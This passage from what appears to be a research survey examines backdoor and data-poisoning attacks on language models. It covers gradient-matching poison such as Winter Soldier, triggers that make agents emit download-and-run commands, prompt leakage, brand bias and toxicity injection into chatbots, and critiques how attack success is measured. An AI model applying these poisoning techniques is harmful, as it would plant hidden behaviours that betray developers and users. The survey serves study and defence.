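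Both papers study attacks on fine-tuning, so their success rates are not estimates for pre-training. The results would carry over only if several other conditions held.

In pre-training, the model would have to learn the trigger from a much smaller share of the data. The ChatGPT study poisoned about 15% of the training examples, 150 times the 0.1% that pre-training studies usually allow. The attacker could also change the labels on those examples. A pre-training corpus has no labels, so the payload must follow the trigger as text in the same document, and the document has to get through the developer's filters.

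A feature trigger would also have to be rare in the clean data. That condition was easier to meet in the classification datasets of 2023 than on today's web, which contains a lot of model-written text. If the trigger is ChatGPT's style, every clean document in that style trains the model not to produce the payload. Developers who rewrite web text with a model before training could also remove the attacker's feature or add it to every page.

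The base model would need the skill that the payload relies on, and the backdoor would have to survive post-training. In *AutoBackdoor*, Li and colleagues tried to make a model write glowing reviews of scientific papers. When they fine-tuned it only on the poisoned mixture, the success rate stayed below 23%, even with half the examples poisoned. The rate reached 56% when they first taught the model to write honest reviews. They call the first procedure training "from scratch", but the model had already been through pre-training and instruction tuning. A model is still acquiring such skills during pre-training, so poison that it encounters early may fail to implant a payload this complicated.

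Hu and colleagues planted backdoors during pre-training with poison written by a general-purpose model. Their triggers were strings, so the experiment is stronger evidence that model-written poison works than that style or paraphrase can serve as a trigger.

### Gradients for a secret the data never contains

When the poison may contain neither the trigger nor the payload, the attacker has no obvious text to write. They need documents that, when a model trains on them, happen to change it in the same way as the forbidden text would. Written as an optimisation problem, the task is

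$$\min_{D_p} \; L_{\text{adv}}(\theta^*) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} L_{\text{train}}(D_{\text{clean}} \cup D_p;\, \theta)$$

Here $D_p$ is the poison, $\theta^*$ are the finished model's parameters, and $L_{\text{adv}}$ is low when that model does what the attacker wants. Evaluating one candidate $D_p$ exactly would take a complete training run, so the attacker can't search for poison this way.

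Wallace and colleagues approximated the training run with one step. They calculated how changing each token of the poison would alter $L_{\text{adv}}$ after that step, and replaced tokens one at a time until none from the trigger phrase remained. Because they did not know the victim's parameters, they averaged over several surrogate models trained with different random seeds and stopped at different points in training.

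In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) found a method for images that needs less computation, called gradient matching. The gradient of a loss is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Each training step moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction. If a poisoned example has nearly the same gradient as the example the attacker can't include, a step that lowers the loss on the poisoned example will also lower it on the other. By their count, an earlier method that simulated training steps on 24 surrogates took as much computation as 8,893 passes through the training data. Gradient matching takes roughly the time of one pass and needs a single surrogate.

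In *Winter Soldier*, the forbidden example is a secret prompt $x^{(s)}$ with a secret response $y^{(s)}$. Its gradient is

$$g_s = -\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y^{(s)} \mid x^{(s)})$$

Let $g_i = -\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_i)$ be the gradient of the ordinary next-token loss on poisoned text $x_i$. The attacker looks for texts that maximise the cosine of the angle between the secret gradient and the sum of the poison gradients:

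$$\cos\Big(g_s, \sum_i g_i\Big) = \frac{g_s \cdot \sum_i g_i}{\lVert g_s \rVert \, \lVert \sum_i g_i \rVert}$$

The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It ignores their lengths. Geiping and colleagues chose it because gradients vary too much in length during training to match exactly.

A model with only two parameters shows what this achieves. Suppose the secret's gradient is $g_s = (1, 0)$, and there are two candidate texts, with gradients $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(0, 1)$. One training step with learning rate $\eta$ on a text with gradient $g$ moves the parameters by $-\eta g$, so for a small step the secret's loss changes by about

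$$\Delta L_s \approx g_s \cdot (-\eta g) = -\eta\,(g_s \cdot g)$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, the results are:

| Text in the training step | Gradient | Cosine with the secret | Change in the secret's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The secret itself | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.10 |
| First candidate | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | −0.08 |
| Second candidate | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |

Training on the first candidate achieves 80% of what training on the secret would, although the text may look nothing like the secret. The other component of the candidate's gradient, 0.6, changes a parameter that has no effect on the secret's loss at this point. As long as the gradients stay the same, training on the second candidate doesn't help, no matter how many times the model does it.

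The gradients change with every training step. Geiping and colleagues proved that, under certain smoothness conditions, the attacker's loss keeps falling if the steps are small enough and the overall training gradient keeps pointing partly in the attacker's direction. But the attacker calculates the match only at the finished surrogate's parameters. The victim starts from random parameters and passes through thousands of other settings, and if it differs in size from the surrogate, its gradients have a different number of components. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the match persists.

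### Why text is harder than images

Gradient matching improves its input through small changes. This is possible with an image, because a pixel can become slightly brighter, but a token can only be swapped for another token, so there is no way to change one text gradually into another. The texts in *Winter Soldier* are 256 tokens long, with 49,136 possible tokens at each position, which gives about $10^{1201}$ possible texts.

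Bouaziz and colleagues avoid this problem by optimising probabilities instead of tokens. For every position in the poisoned text, they keep a score for each token in the vocabulary and convert the scores into probabilities. Language models represent each token internally as a vector, called an embedding. At each position, the surrogate receives the average of these vectors, weighted by the probabilities, instead of a single token's embedding. This average changes smoothly with the scores, so the researchers can calculate which scores to raise and which to lower to improve the cosine.

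A plain average might end up as an even blend of many tokens that matches no real text. They instead use the Gumbel-Softmax relaxation, which adds random noise to the scores before converting them to weights, so that the weights behave like a softened random draw of one token. After optimisation, they sample one token at each position and turn the result back into text.

This procedure takes the gradient of an expression that already contains gradients, so the attacker needs the surrogate's parameters, not just access through a company's interface.

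### The *Winter Soldier* experiments

Bouaziz and colleagues present their method as a way to prove that someone trained on a dataset. A publisher hides a secret in its data, later gives the secret prompt to a suspect model, and checks whether the secret response ranks among the most likely continuations. *Data Taggants* (2024) had earlier applied the same idea to images.

They followed the training recipe of SmolLM, a family of small open models. They trained the surrogates on 20 billion tokens of clean text, or 100 billion for the smallest size. They used these surrogates to craft 64 poisoned texts for each secret, then scattered copies through a new training set until the poison made up 0.003% of its tokens. In a set of 5 billion tokens, that is 150,000 tokens, or nearly 600 insertions. They then trained the victims on this data from a new random initialisation, using 5 billion tokens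 for the models with 135 million and 360 million parameters and 10 billion tokens for those with 1.4 billion parameters.

The main comparison used a 360-million-parameter victim model and four secrets, each with a one-token response. It measured success with a p-value, the probability that a model trained without the poison would rank the secret responses as highly by chance. Gradient matching reached p-values near $10^{-14}$. The baseline, "pairwise" poison, reached $10^{-4}$ at best. It consists of random text with one token from the prompt and one from the response placed in their correct positions. So the crafted texts do more than teach the model that certain tokens go together. Canaries, in which the full secret appears in the training data, worked best, and Bouaziz and colleagues treat them as the upper bound. As with the film reviews, an attacker who doesn't mind the secret being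 visible does better by including it in the training data.

The gap widened with larger victim models and longer responses. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model and four responses of five tokens, the p-value was about $10^{-55}$, compared with $1.6 \times 10^{-3}$ for the pairwise baseline. The poison did not significantly change the models' scores on standard benchmarks.

These p-values are overwhelming evidence that the poison had an effect, but they don't measure how reliably a model produces the secret. The ICLR version gives two very different figures for a 360-million-parameter model with the same response length, amount of data and poisoning rate. In one table, 80% of the secret response's tokens are among the model's 20 most likely guesses, and in another, only 25% are. Some secrets may be much easier to plant than others. With so few secrets per experiment, the average could depend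 heavily on which ones were drawn.

The poisoning may also be less indirect than Bouaziz and colleagues suggest. They write that the target behaviour shares no sequence of tokens with the poison, but the sample texts they print repeat pieces of the end of the secret sequence, up to three tokens in a row, though not the complete response. The optimisation seems to have partly reproduced the manual technique of scattering fragments. This makes sense because including a response token is an easy way to make that token more likely. The link to the secret prompt is harder to explain this way, and the weak performance of the pairwise baseline suggests that gradients matter there.

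The method has been limited as an attack so far. The payload was a few random tokens, and the trigger was a page of gibberish that someone would have to enter. Although the secret was concealed, a standard quality classifier rejected all the poisoned texts. Bouaziz and colleagues warn that others could use the technique to plant biases or vulnerabilities, but they didn't test such a payload.

### When the surrogate differs from the victim

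The 2025 version of the paper assumes that the attacker knows the victim's architecture and tokenizer. The ICLR version in one place assumes only that the victim is a Transformer, the design behind practically all current language models, but its limitations section still lists a known tokenizer as an assumption. In both versions, the victim's new random initialisation already makes it a different model from the surrogate, and the poison still works.

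Bouaziz and colleagues tested all nine pairings of surrogate and victim across their three model sizes. The largest model also used a different form of attention, the mechanism a Transformer uses to combine information from different positions. They report that the poison transferred between sizes and that larger surrogates made better poison. For the 135-million-parameter victim, the p-values were $8.13 \times 10^{-4}$ with a surrogate of the same size, $2.48 \times 10^{-7}$ with the 360-million-parameter surrogate and $3.37 \times 10^{-11}$ with the 1.4-billion-parameter one.

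These differences are less decisive than they look, because each experiment had only four one-token secrets. The probability that a given secret token is among a model's ten most likely guesses by chance is $q = 10/49{,}136$. The probability of one hit in four is then about $4q \approx 8.1 \times 10^{-4}$, of two hits $6q^2 \approx 2.5 \times 10^{-7}$, and of three hits $4q^3 \approx 3.4 \times 10^{-11}$. These match the three reported values, so the surrogates evidently got one, two and three hits out of four. This is decent evidence that poison can transfer between model sizes, but weak evidence that a larger surrogate is better.

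The ICLR version adds two more tests. In one, the victim trained on different documents from the same sources. The share of secret tokens among the top 20 guesses was the same as before: 20% for the smallest victim, 80% for the middle one and 100% for the largest. In the other, a 360-million-parameter victim used Llama 3's tokenizer. The 2025 version had said that transfer to another tokenizer was "not guaranteed". Over two training runs with five secrets, the score was 59%, far above chance. An attacker who guesses the tokenizer wrong may therefore lose only some effectiveness, though the evidence is limited to one alternative tokenizer and one model size.

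An outsider targeting a commercial model would face larger differences between surrogate and victim than any of these. In the experiments, the surrogates and victims shared a training recipe and drew their data from the same two sources, and the surrogates had trained on 2 to 20 times as much text as the victims. A real attacker's surrogate would almost certainly be smaller than the victim and trained on less text, with a different mixture of data. However, larger victims learned the secrets more easily in these experiments, and if that trend continues, it might make up for a poor surrogate. The largest victim had only 1.4 billion parameters, so extrapolating to the largest commercial models is little better than guessing.

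Research on removing toxicity gives some independent support for transfer. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) describes a method that uses one model to estimate which training tokens make a model toxic, then uses those estimates to retrain another model. The choice of the first model made little difference, and Pythia-160M, the smallest, often did about as well as Llama-3.2-1B, the largest. So at least some judgements about how a text affects a model in training carry over from one model to another. However, picking out toxic words already in the data is much easier than constructing a text to teach a random secret, and all these models were small.

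An attacker who knows which model will be trained on the poisoned text can control the effect much more finely. In *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a text generator to paraphrase Wikipedia articles. They used gradients taken through the target model's own training to calculate how much giving each paraphrase more weight would have advanced their goal, and used the result as the generator's reward. After ordinary training on the paraphrases, the changes in one corner of GPT-2's output layer formed a QR code.

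This level of control depended on simulating the training closely. In a version with a smaller picture, a generator rewarded on all 96 steps of GPT-2's training got every pixel right, while generators rewarded on 1 or 8 steps did not. The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates, also mattered. When Thrush and colleagues used plain gradient descent in the simulation, the data failed, even if they then trained GPT-2 with Adam, which had worked elsewhere. They could run these simulations because GPT-2's parameters are public and they controlled its further training. Someone poisoning a future model's pre-training would have to guess the architecture, data and optimiser, and would have no starting checkpoint to work from.

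## What counts as a successful attack

A backdoor takes more checking than the QR code of Thrush and colleagues, which they could check pixel by pixel. By definition, the payload must appear with the trigger and not without it. A model that answers every question in German would pass a test for a trigger that switches the output to German, but nobody would release it. The attacker also needs the model to remain as capable as it would have been without the poison.

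### Attack success rate, clean accuracy and near-trigger accuracy

Take $n$ prompts and run each through the model $f$ three times: with the trigger $t$, with nothing added, and with a string $t'$ that resembles the trigger. As before, $B$ is the set of outputs that count as the payload. The attack success rate (ASR), clean accuracy (CA) and near-trigger accuracy (NTA) are then

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\#\{i : f(x_i + t) \in B\}}{n} \qquad \text{CA} = \frac{\#\{i : f(x_i) \notin B\}}{n} \qquad \text{NTA} = \frac{\#\{i : f(x_i + t') \notin B\}}{n}$$

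The attacker wants all three to be high. Here is an invented example for a backdoor that switches the output to German:

| Prompt | With the trigger | With nothing added | With a similar string |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | German | English | English |
| 2 | German | English | German |
| 3 | German | English | English |
| 4 | English | English | English |
| 5 | German | English | English |

Four of the five triggered outputs are in German, so the ASR is 80%. All five outputs with nothing added are in English, so the clean accuracy is 100%. One of the five similar strings set off the backdoor, so the near-trigger accuracy is 80%.

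Near-trigger accuracy measures how precisely the model has learned the trigger. In the Pythia models that Souly and colleagues poisoned late in pre-training, clean accuracy stayed intact but near-trigger accuracy fell somewhat. A tester who tries odd strings would therefore have a better chance of finding the backdoor. Further training on clean text quickly restored near-trigger accuracy.

General ability needs a separate test, usually a set of benchmarks, and the poisoned model should be compared with one that had the same training without the poison. In a fine-tuning experiment by Souly and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 95% of the questions in an easy science benchmark correctly before fine-tuning, and 75% after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. Fine-tuning without any poison lowered the score to 50%, so the drop to 75% is not evidence that the poison reduced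 the model's ability.

Benchmarks can also miss damage. The models that Hu and colleagues trained were close to guessing on one of five benchmarks, and such a score has little room to fall. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, use a finer measure, the relative rise in perplexity on clean text:

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{perplexity of the poisoned model}}{\text{perplexity of a matched clean model}} - 1$$

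If the clean model's perplexity is 10 and the poisoned model's is 10.3, $\Delta$ is 3%. Halder and colleagues did not test for a backdoor, and they used more poison than backdoor studies do, so their results concern only the harm to general ability.

### Two thresholds for gibberish

Souly and colleagues gave their models 300 text openings with and without the trigger, sampled continuations, and compared the average perplexity. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised average perplexity by more than 50, because the text was then noticeably worse. Zhang and colleagues instead used the share of replies whose perplexity exceeds 100 under a separate judge model.

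These criteria can give different results, partly because models start with different perplexities. According to charts published by Anthropic, an AI company that took part in the study by Souly and colleagues, perplexity without the trigger was about 25 to 50 for the models with 600 million parameters and 10 to 30 for those with 2 billion. A rise of 50 would bring the smaller models to between 75 and 100 and the larger ones to between 60 and 80, which would meet the first criterion but not the second.

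An average also doesn't show how many replies are affected. If 270 of 300 triggered replies have a perplexity of 20, like the untriggered ones, and the other 30 have a perplexity of 1,020, the average is 120. That is a rise of 100, twice the threshold, even though only 10% of the replies are gibberish. In the attacks that Souly and colleagues counted as successes, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training, so the exact threshold hardly affects their conclusions.

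Perplexity also depends on which model computes it. A model that has memorised a fixed string of nonsense assigns it a high probability, so the string has low perplexity under that model but high perplexity under a separate one. Souly and colleagues do not say which model they used, but this problem is unlikely in their case because every poisoned document contains fresh random tokens.

Some papers may report perplexity on a different scale. Bouaziz and colleagues report a perplexity of 8.6 for their poisoned texts, which are plainly gibberish. On the usual scale, 8.6 would indicate very predictable prose. The figure is probably the natural logarithm of the perplexity, which would then be about 5,400.

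### Measures for other payloads

Language switching is easier to score because researchers can count the replies in the wrong language. Souly and colleagues chose it partly for this reason and partly because the count depends little on how capable the model is. A harmfulness score might rise just because a larger model writes better answers.

Counting can also measure attacks that make a model output a command. Hu and colleagues searched each output for a command that would download and run the attacker's script, and did not count a bare mention of the script's address. They didn't run the commands, but used another model to judge a sample of those from their more successful type of poison. It rated 98.5% of the commands produced with one kind of trigger as working, and 93.7% of those produced with the other.

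For prompt theft, where the payload is a copy of the model's own confidential instructions, a reply can be partly successful. Zhang and colleagues measure the leak as

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{length of the longest common subsequence of prompt and reply}}{\text{length of the prompt}}$$

A common subsequence is a series of tokens that appear in both texts in the same order, but not necessarily next to each other. If the prompt is "the secret code is blue seven" and the reply is "the code is seven", all four words of the reply count, and the leakage is 4/6, or 67%. The reply "seven is the code" uses the same words but scores only 33%, because at most two of them follow the prompt's order. The formula doesn't penalise long replies, so a rambling reply can score above zero by chance.

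To measure bias, researchers compare the probabilities of two prepared answers. Zhang and colleagues count a success when

$$p(y^+ \mid x) > p(y^- \mid x)$$

where $y^+$ favours the attacker's product and $y^-$ favours its competitor. Graf and colleagues use answers that are identical except that the brand names are swapped, so differences in length and style mostly cancel out. This test can detect a slight leaning that would rarely show up in the model's replies. If $y^+$ has a probability of 0.0002 and $y^-$ has 0.0001, the attack counts as a success, even though the model will almost always write something else, perhaps that both brands are fine.

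For the secret responses in *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz and colleagues count how often the next correct token is among the model's $\ell$ most likely guesses, given the secret prompt and the correct response so far. The share of hits is the top-$\ell$ accuracy. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the chance of an accidental hit is $\ell/V$, so the p-value for $h$ hits among $m$ tokens follows from the binomial distribution:

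$$p\text{-value} = \sum_{j=h}^{m} \binom{m}{j} \left(\frac{\ell}{V}\right)^{j} \left(1 - \frac{\ell}{V}\right)^{m-j}$$

With 20 response tokens, $\ell = 20$ and $V = 49{,}136$, two hits give a p-value of about $3 \times 10^{-5}$, even though the model missed the other 18 tokens when given the correct preceding ones.

### Pass@k and the number of attempts

Software usually picks a model's tokens with some randomness, so the same prompt can fail once and succeed the next time. Pass@k is the share of prompts on which at least one of $k$ sampled outputs shows the payload. If every sample has the same probability $p$ of success, then

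$$\text{Pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If a backdoor works with probability $p = 0.02$ on each attempt, the probability that it works at least once in $k = 32$ independent attempts is $1 - 0.98^{32} \approx 0.48$. A metric that counts any success among the 32 attempts therefore gives this backdoor a score of about 48%, even though it fails on 98% of attempts.

The formula's estimate is too high when prompts differ in how easily they set off the backdoor, as real prompts do. In one training run by Hu and colleagues, the payload appeared in 4.0% of samples. If every prompt had the same chance of producing it, Pass@32 would be 73%, but the measured value was 20%. The payload appeared only on that fifth of the prompts, in about 20% of their samples on average.

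Hu and colleagues use Pass@32 for their main results because a deployed agent encounters the trigger across many turns and users, and the attacker needs to succeed only once. This describes the threat fairly, but I would not read Pass@32 as the probability of a successful attack.

The Pass@32 test runs the same prompt 32 times, but different users write different prompts. If 10,000 agents each read the trigger once and the average success rate per sample is 1.8%, about 180 of them will produce the command, regardless of the Pass@32 score. If the attacker is targeting one person whose agent reads the trigger once, the attack has a 1.8% chance of success.

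Repeated attempts are realistic when the attacker can query the model directly, as when stealing a chatbot's hidden prompt. Zhang and colleagues therefore take the highest leakage among ten replies. The attacker can't be certain which reply is best, but text that recurs in several of them is a strong hint. An agent that reruns the same job every night also gives the attacker many attempts, but these help only if its output varies. If the software always picks the most likely token, 32 attempts will all produce the same output.

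More attempts per prompt also produce more false alarms. Without the trigger, the poisoned models of Hu and colleagues produced the payload in at most 0.06% of samples, but with 32 tries per prompt, they produced it at least once on up to 1.0% of prompts. A Pass@32 of 1% is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor unless the same test without the trigger gives a clearly lower figure.

### Testing base models or finished models

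Researchers can test for a backdoor that produces gibberish during pre-training, because a reasonably trained base model seldom produces gibberish unprompted. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests is harder to test, because a base model tends to continue harmful text with or without a trigger. The backdoor becomes visible only after safety training has taught the model to refuse. Similarly, Anthropic says researchers must fine-tune a model to write code before they can reliably measure a backdoor that inserts vulnerable code.

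When an attack can only be measured after post-training, every pre-training run has to finish and go through the later stages before it yields a single measurement, and researchers can't watch the backdoor form. Souly and colleagues could follow 72 models throughout pre-training because their backdoor made models produce gibberish, which can be measured before post-training.

Because of this convenience, researchers tend to study simple payloads, which are probably also the easiest to learn. Souly and colleagues observe that most of the payloads that stand out in a base model make its output collapse, for instance into gibberish or one repeated phrase. They added language switching because it requires a more specific change, but continuing a text in German is still much simpler than hiding a flaw in working code. The best evidence on how much poison an attacker needs therefore comes from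 simple payloads, which may need the least poison.

Testing a base model can also underestimate or overestimate an attack's effect on the finished model. With a rare-string trigger, Hu and colleagues' largest base models produced the payload on only 0.4% of prompts, because they had not yet learned the test's chat format. After supervised fine-tuning, the figure was 13.1%. For brand preferences, Graf and colleagues saw the opposite, with the poison's effect in their largest model falling from 19.0 percentage points to 2.6 after fine-tuning. Part of that drop may come from the test, since they questioned the base models in the same format as the poison and the fine-tuned models in a chat template.

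### Controls

Measuring the poison's effect requires comparing the poisoned model's score with that of a clean model of the same size on the same test, because the clean model may also score above zero. In the brand tests by Graf and colleagues, the smallest clean model preferred the attacker's brand 56.5% of the time after fine-tuning, more than the largest poisoned model at 54.0%.

Testing the trigger on an unpoisoned model, as Hu and colleagues did, also rules out the possibility that the string itself confuses models. In Souly and colleagues' gibberish experiments, every model trained on at least 100 poisoned documents. But 100 documents did not produce a working backdoor, so the models trained on that number serve much the same purpose as an unpoisoned control.

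The reverse control gives neutral text to the poisoned model. Hu and colleagues replaced their rare-string trigger with a harmless identifier and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. Bouaziz and colleagues tried ordinary prompts, random characters and random tokens. The random tokens are the most informative because the secret prompt also consists of random tokens, but the researchers show only sample outputs and give no rate.

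Hu and colleagues tested file paths as triggers without a control this close. The prompts were setup requests, such as configuring a group of servers with a remote script, and downloading a script is a natural response to them. Hu and colleagues had removed such requests from the rare-string tests because the requests might set off the payload without the trigger. They report no test of the same setup requests with another company's path. The poison clearly caused the payload, since clean models never produced it, but it is uncertain how much depends on the company's name and how much on the type of request.

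Results also vary between training runs that differ only in their random seed. For file-path triggers in the model with 1.7 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues report an average Pass@32 of 51.9% at the end of training, but the three runs ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. This range is not a margin of error. If the runs are independent, a fourth is as likely as any of the others to be the highest or the lowest, so it has a 50% chance of falling outside the range of the first three.

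## Toxicity as the measure of success

Some backdoors make a model produce abusive text. Researchers usually test for this by scoring the outputs with a toxicity classifier, because insults vary too much to find by searching for a fixed string, and reading thousands of outputs by hand is slow.

### What a toxicity classifier does

A toxicity classifier estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that a person would call a text toxic. It is often a small language model, such as BERT, fine-tuned on comments that people have labeled. One popular training set consists of comments by Wikipedia editors, labeled for categories such as insults and severe toxicity.

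The researcher picks a threshold, and a text counts as toxic if its probability score is above it. A text with a score of 0.7 is toxic at a threshold of 0.5 but acceptable at 0.9. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but misses more toxic text. In *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots*, Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues (2023) tried Perspective, a scoring service from Google, on toxic messages they had generated for an attack. At the recommended threshold of 0.9, Perspective caught only 17.3% of the messages, so they lowered the threshold to 0.5.

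A toxicity classifier's accuracy is usually described by its recall, the share of toxic texts that it flags, and its precision, the share of flagged texts that are toxic.

Larger language models can also detect toxicity. Llama Guard, a family of models from Meta, labels a conversation as safe or unsafe according to a list of hazards. In *Optimus*, Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues (2025) asked an ordinary chat model, Llama-2-Chat, whether it would be safe to write the next turn of a conversation. They counted the conversation as toxic if "no" had a probability of at least 0.5. This method's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 90%, compared with 75% for OpenAI's moderation service and 70% for Perspective. The model's answer can depend on how the question is worded, so they averaged over ten wordings.

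### Toxic language and harmful help

A toxicity score is a poor test for a backdoor that switches off a model's refusals, because it measures toxic language rather than compliance with harmful requests. If someone asks a model how to break into a house, an insult would score as toxic without helping the burglar, while polite instructions would help and contain no toxic language.

Toxicity detectors can miss even replies that hurt the user directly. Cheruvu and colleagues tested one category called "risk ignorance", in which a user hints at something like self-harm and the reply overlooks it. Perspective caught 20% of these replies and OpenAI's service caught 37%. By comparison, Perspective caught 84% of replies that agreed with a toxic remark.

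Compliance with harmful requests has to be measured separately from toxicity. In their fine-tuning experiments, Souly and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether each reply complied, using the grading prompt from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful questions. A simpler method is to search for phrases such as "I apologize" and count every other reply as compliance, but this overstates the harm. Wang and Shu (2023) used this method in *Trojan Activation Attack* and noticed that a model that had stopped refusing could still do the task badly. For example, the code it produced for writing spam emails was plainly poor.

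### A backdoor in GPT-2

In *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, Lamparth and Reuel (2023) give a clear early example of using toxicity to measure a backdoor's success. They poisoned GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters) after pre-training, by fine-tuning it on paragraphs from a collection of books. In 3% of the paragraphs, they inserted a three-word trigger phrase near the beginning and replaced a later sentence with a highly toxic comment.

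They then gave the model short openings with and without the trigger and ran a public toxicity classifier on the continuations. If $p_{\text{tox}}(y)$ is the classifier's probability for an output $y$, their two measures are

$$\text{ASR} = \text{average of } p_{\text{tox}} \text{ with the trigger} \qquad \text{ATR} = \text{average of } p_{\text{tox}} \text{ without it}$$

The poisoned model had an ASR of 0.29 and an accidental trigger rate (ATR) of 0.03, while the original GPT-2 scored 0.00 on both. So the poison made the model much more toxic after the trigger and slightly more toxic without it.

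The ASR here is an average probability, so 0.29 does not necessarily mean that 29% of the outputs were toxic. The average is 0.29 if 29 of 100 outputs score 1 and the rest score 0, but also if all 100 score 0.29, in which case a threshold of 0.5 would flag none of them. The average equals the expected share of toxic outputs only if the classifier is well calibrated, meaning that people would judge about 29% of texts scoring 0.29 to be toxic.

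An average suited their aim of finding the parts of the network that carry the backdoor. They replaced the output of one component at a time with its mean value and measured how far the ASR fell. For several components in the early layers, it fell from 0.29 to between 0.13 and 0.19, a partial weakening that a yes-or-no measure might have hidden.

A low ASR can be misleading. When Lamparth and Reuel replaced a component of the first layer in this way, the ASR fell to 0.00 because the model could no longer write coherent language and the classifier found nothing toxic in its output. They avoided mistaking this for a cure because they also checked coherence and the loss on ordinary text.

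The researchers avoided the classifier in a set of toy models with 338,000 parameters. These models trained on strings of words drawn from lists of positive, negative and sometimes neutral words, so the researchers only had to count how many of the ten most likely next words were negative. This measure is unambiguous, but the training text bears little resemblance to real language.

### Chatbots that learn abuse from users

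In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, and withdrew it soon afterwards because users had taught it to be abusive. Weeks and colleagues simulated this kind of attack on a chatbot whose developer regularly fine-tunes it on recent conversations with users, some of whom are automated accounts run by the attacker. The poison enters after the chatbot's release, even later than in the GPT-2 experiment.

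In the backdoor version of the attack, the malicious account sends a harmless message containing a trigger word, waits for the chatbot to answer, and then sends an insult. The next round of fine-tuning teaches the chatbot to respond with insults after the trigger. Weeks and colleagues report the share of replies that their classifier flagged as toxic. With poison in 30% of conversations, a chatbot with 140 million parameters gave toxic replies to 89.6% of messages containing the trigger and 3.3% of other messages.

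The second chatbot, Meta's BlenderBot, resisted varied insults, and only 2.2% of its replies to the trigger were toxic. The rate rose to 99.5% when the insults were more repetitive. BlenderBot's developers had trained it on conversations chosen for qualities such as empathy, which may explain its resistance to varied insults.

These experiments also show why researchers want an automatic measure. To test attacks without a trigger, Weeks and colleagues ran five trials of 2,000 replies for each combination of three attack methods, two chatbots and at least three amounts of poison. They therefore had at least 180,000 replies to score. Toxicity is also an easily understood harm, familiar from the chatbot Tay, whereas a rise in perplexity is harder to relate to what users experience.

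Cheruvu and colleagues later used the same kind of score to study untriggered poison in fine-tuning data. When 30% of the examples were offensive, Llama-2-Chat gave toxic replies to 50.8% of toxic messages. After fine-tuning on only clean conversations, it still did so for 8.8%, which they attribute to toxicity already present in the base model.

### The toxicity tests in *BackdoorLLM*

*BackdoorLLM*, a benchmark by Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), covers several kinds of attack, including data poisoning. Its toxicity tests, however, use Wang and Shu's method of changing a model's internal activations while it is running, and involve no poisoned data.

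The attacker collects the activations for the model's normal answers and for answers from a model without safety training. The average difference between the two is a "steering vector". Adding a multiple of this vector at one layer pushes the model toward the second kind of answer. This requires control over the running model, which someone who publishes web pages does not have. The benchmark's "with trigger" score is the score with steering on.

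The prompts come from ToxiGen, a set of machine-written sentences about 13 minority groups. Li and colleagues report these shares of toxic replies when the model answers freely:

| Model | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 17.3% | 82.9% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 27.1% | 85.9% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58.1% | 77.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 45.3% | 99.1% |

The left-hand column matters as much as the right. Llama-3-8B already counted as toxic more than half the time before the attack. In a second format, where the model chose between two prepared answers, it scored 95.6% without steering and 80.7% with it. The attack had lowered the score, but a reader who saw only the 80.7% would think it had worked very well.

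It is also doubtful how much of this is toxicity. Wang and Shu identified refusals by searching for certain phrases, then ran a classifier on the remaining replies. In all eight tests, refusals and toxic replies together made up 96% to 100% of all replies, so nearly every reply that wasn't a refusal counted as toxic. A reply that calmly disputed the prompt should have counted as neither, though some may have been counted as refusals because the list of phrases included "discriminates against". In practice, the score mostly measures how often the model fails to refuse.

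The two papers also report different toxicity rates for the same unattacked model. Wang and Shu report that 2.7% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's replies were toxic, while *BackdoorLLM* reports 17.3%. Both used 700 ToxiGen prompts, and *BackdoorLLM* ran Wang and Shu's published code. Neither paper explains the gap, which is larger than many effects one might want to measure. Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even when the benchmark has the same name.

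None of these four experiments put toxic poison into pre-training:

| Study | Where the attack enters | What sets it off | Toxicity without it | Toxicity with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamparth and Reuel | Fine-tuning | Three-word phrase | 0.03 (average probability) | 0.29 |
| Weeks and colleagues, smaller chatbot | Fine-tuning after release | One word | 3.3% | 89.6% |
| Cheruvu and colleagues, Llama-2-Chat | Fine-tuning | Nothing, always active | 8.8% (clean training) | 50.8% |
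| Li and colleagues, Llama-2-7B-Chat | Running model | Steering vector | 17.3% | 82.9% |

These results show that toxicity scores can detect large changes in behaviour, but they don't include an estimate of how much toxic web text an attacker would need.

### The baseline depends on the prompts

Much of the variation in the clean scores probably comes from the prompts. Weeks and colleagues' unpoisoned chatbots gave toxic replies to at most 0.04% of harmless messages and about 0.6% of toxic ones. ToxiGen prompts are often hateful, and a model that continues the text will produce more of the same. But harmless prompts don't guarantee a baseline of zero. *Why So Toxic?* (2022) found that some non-toxic messages drew toxic replies from public chatbots that nobody had deliberately poisoned, and presented a tool that generates such messages.

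Small effects are harder to detect when the baseline is high. If an attack raises the share of toxic replies from 17% to 19%, a researcher needs nearly 3,000 outputs from each model for the difference to reach twice its standard error. By contrast, Hu and colleagues looked for a particular command, which their clean models never produced. If a backdoor produces such a command 2% of the time, 150 outputs have a 95% chance of containing at least one.

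### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

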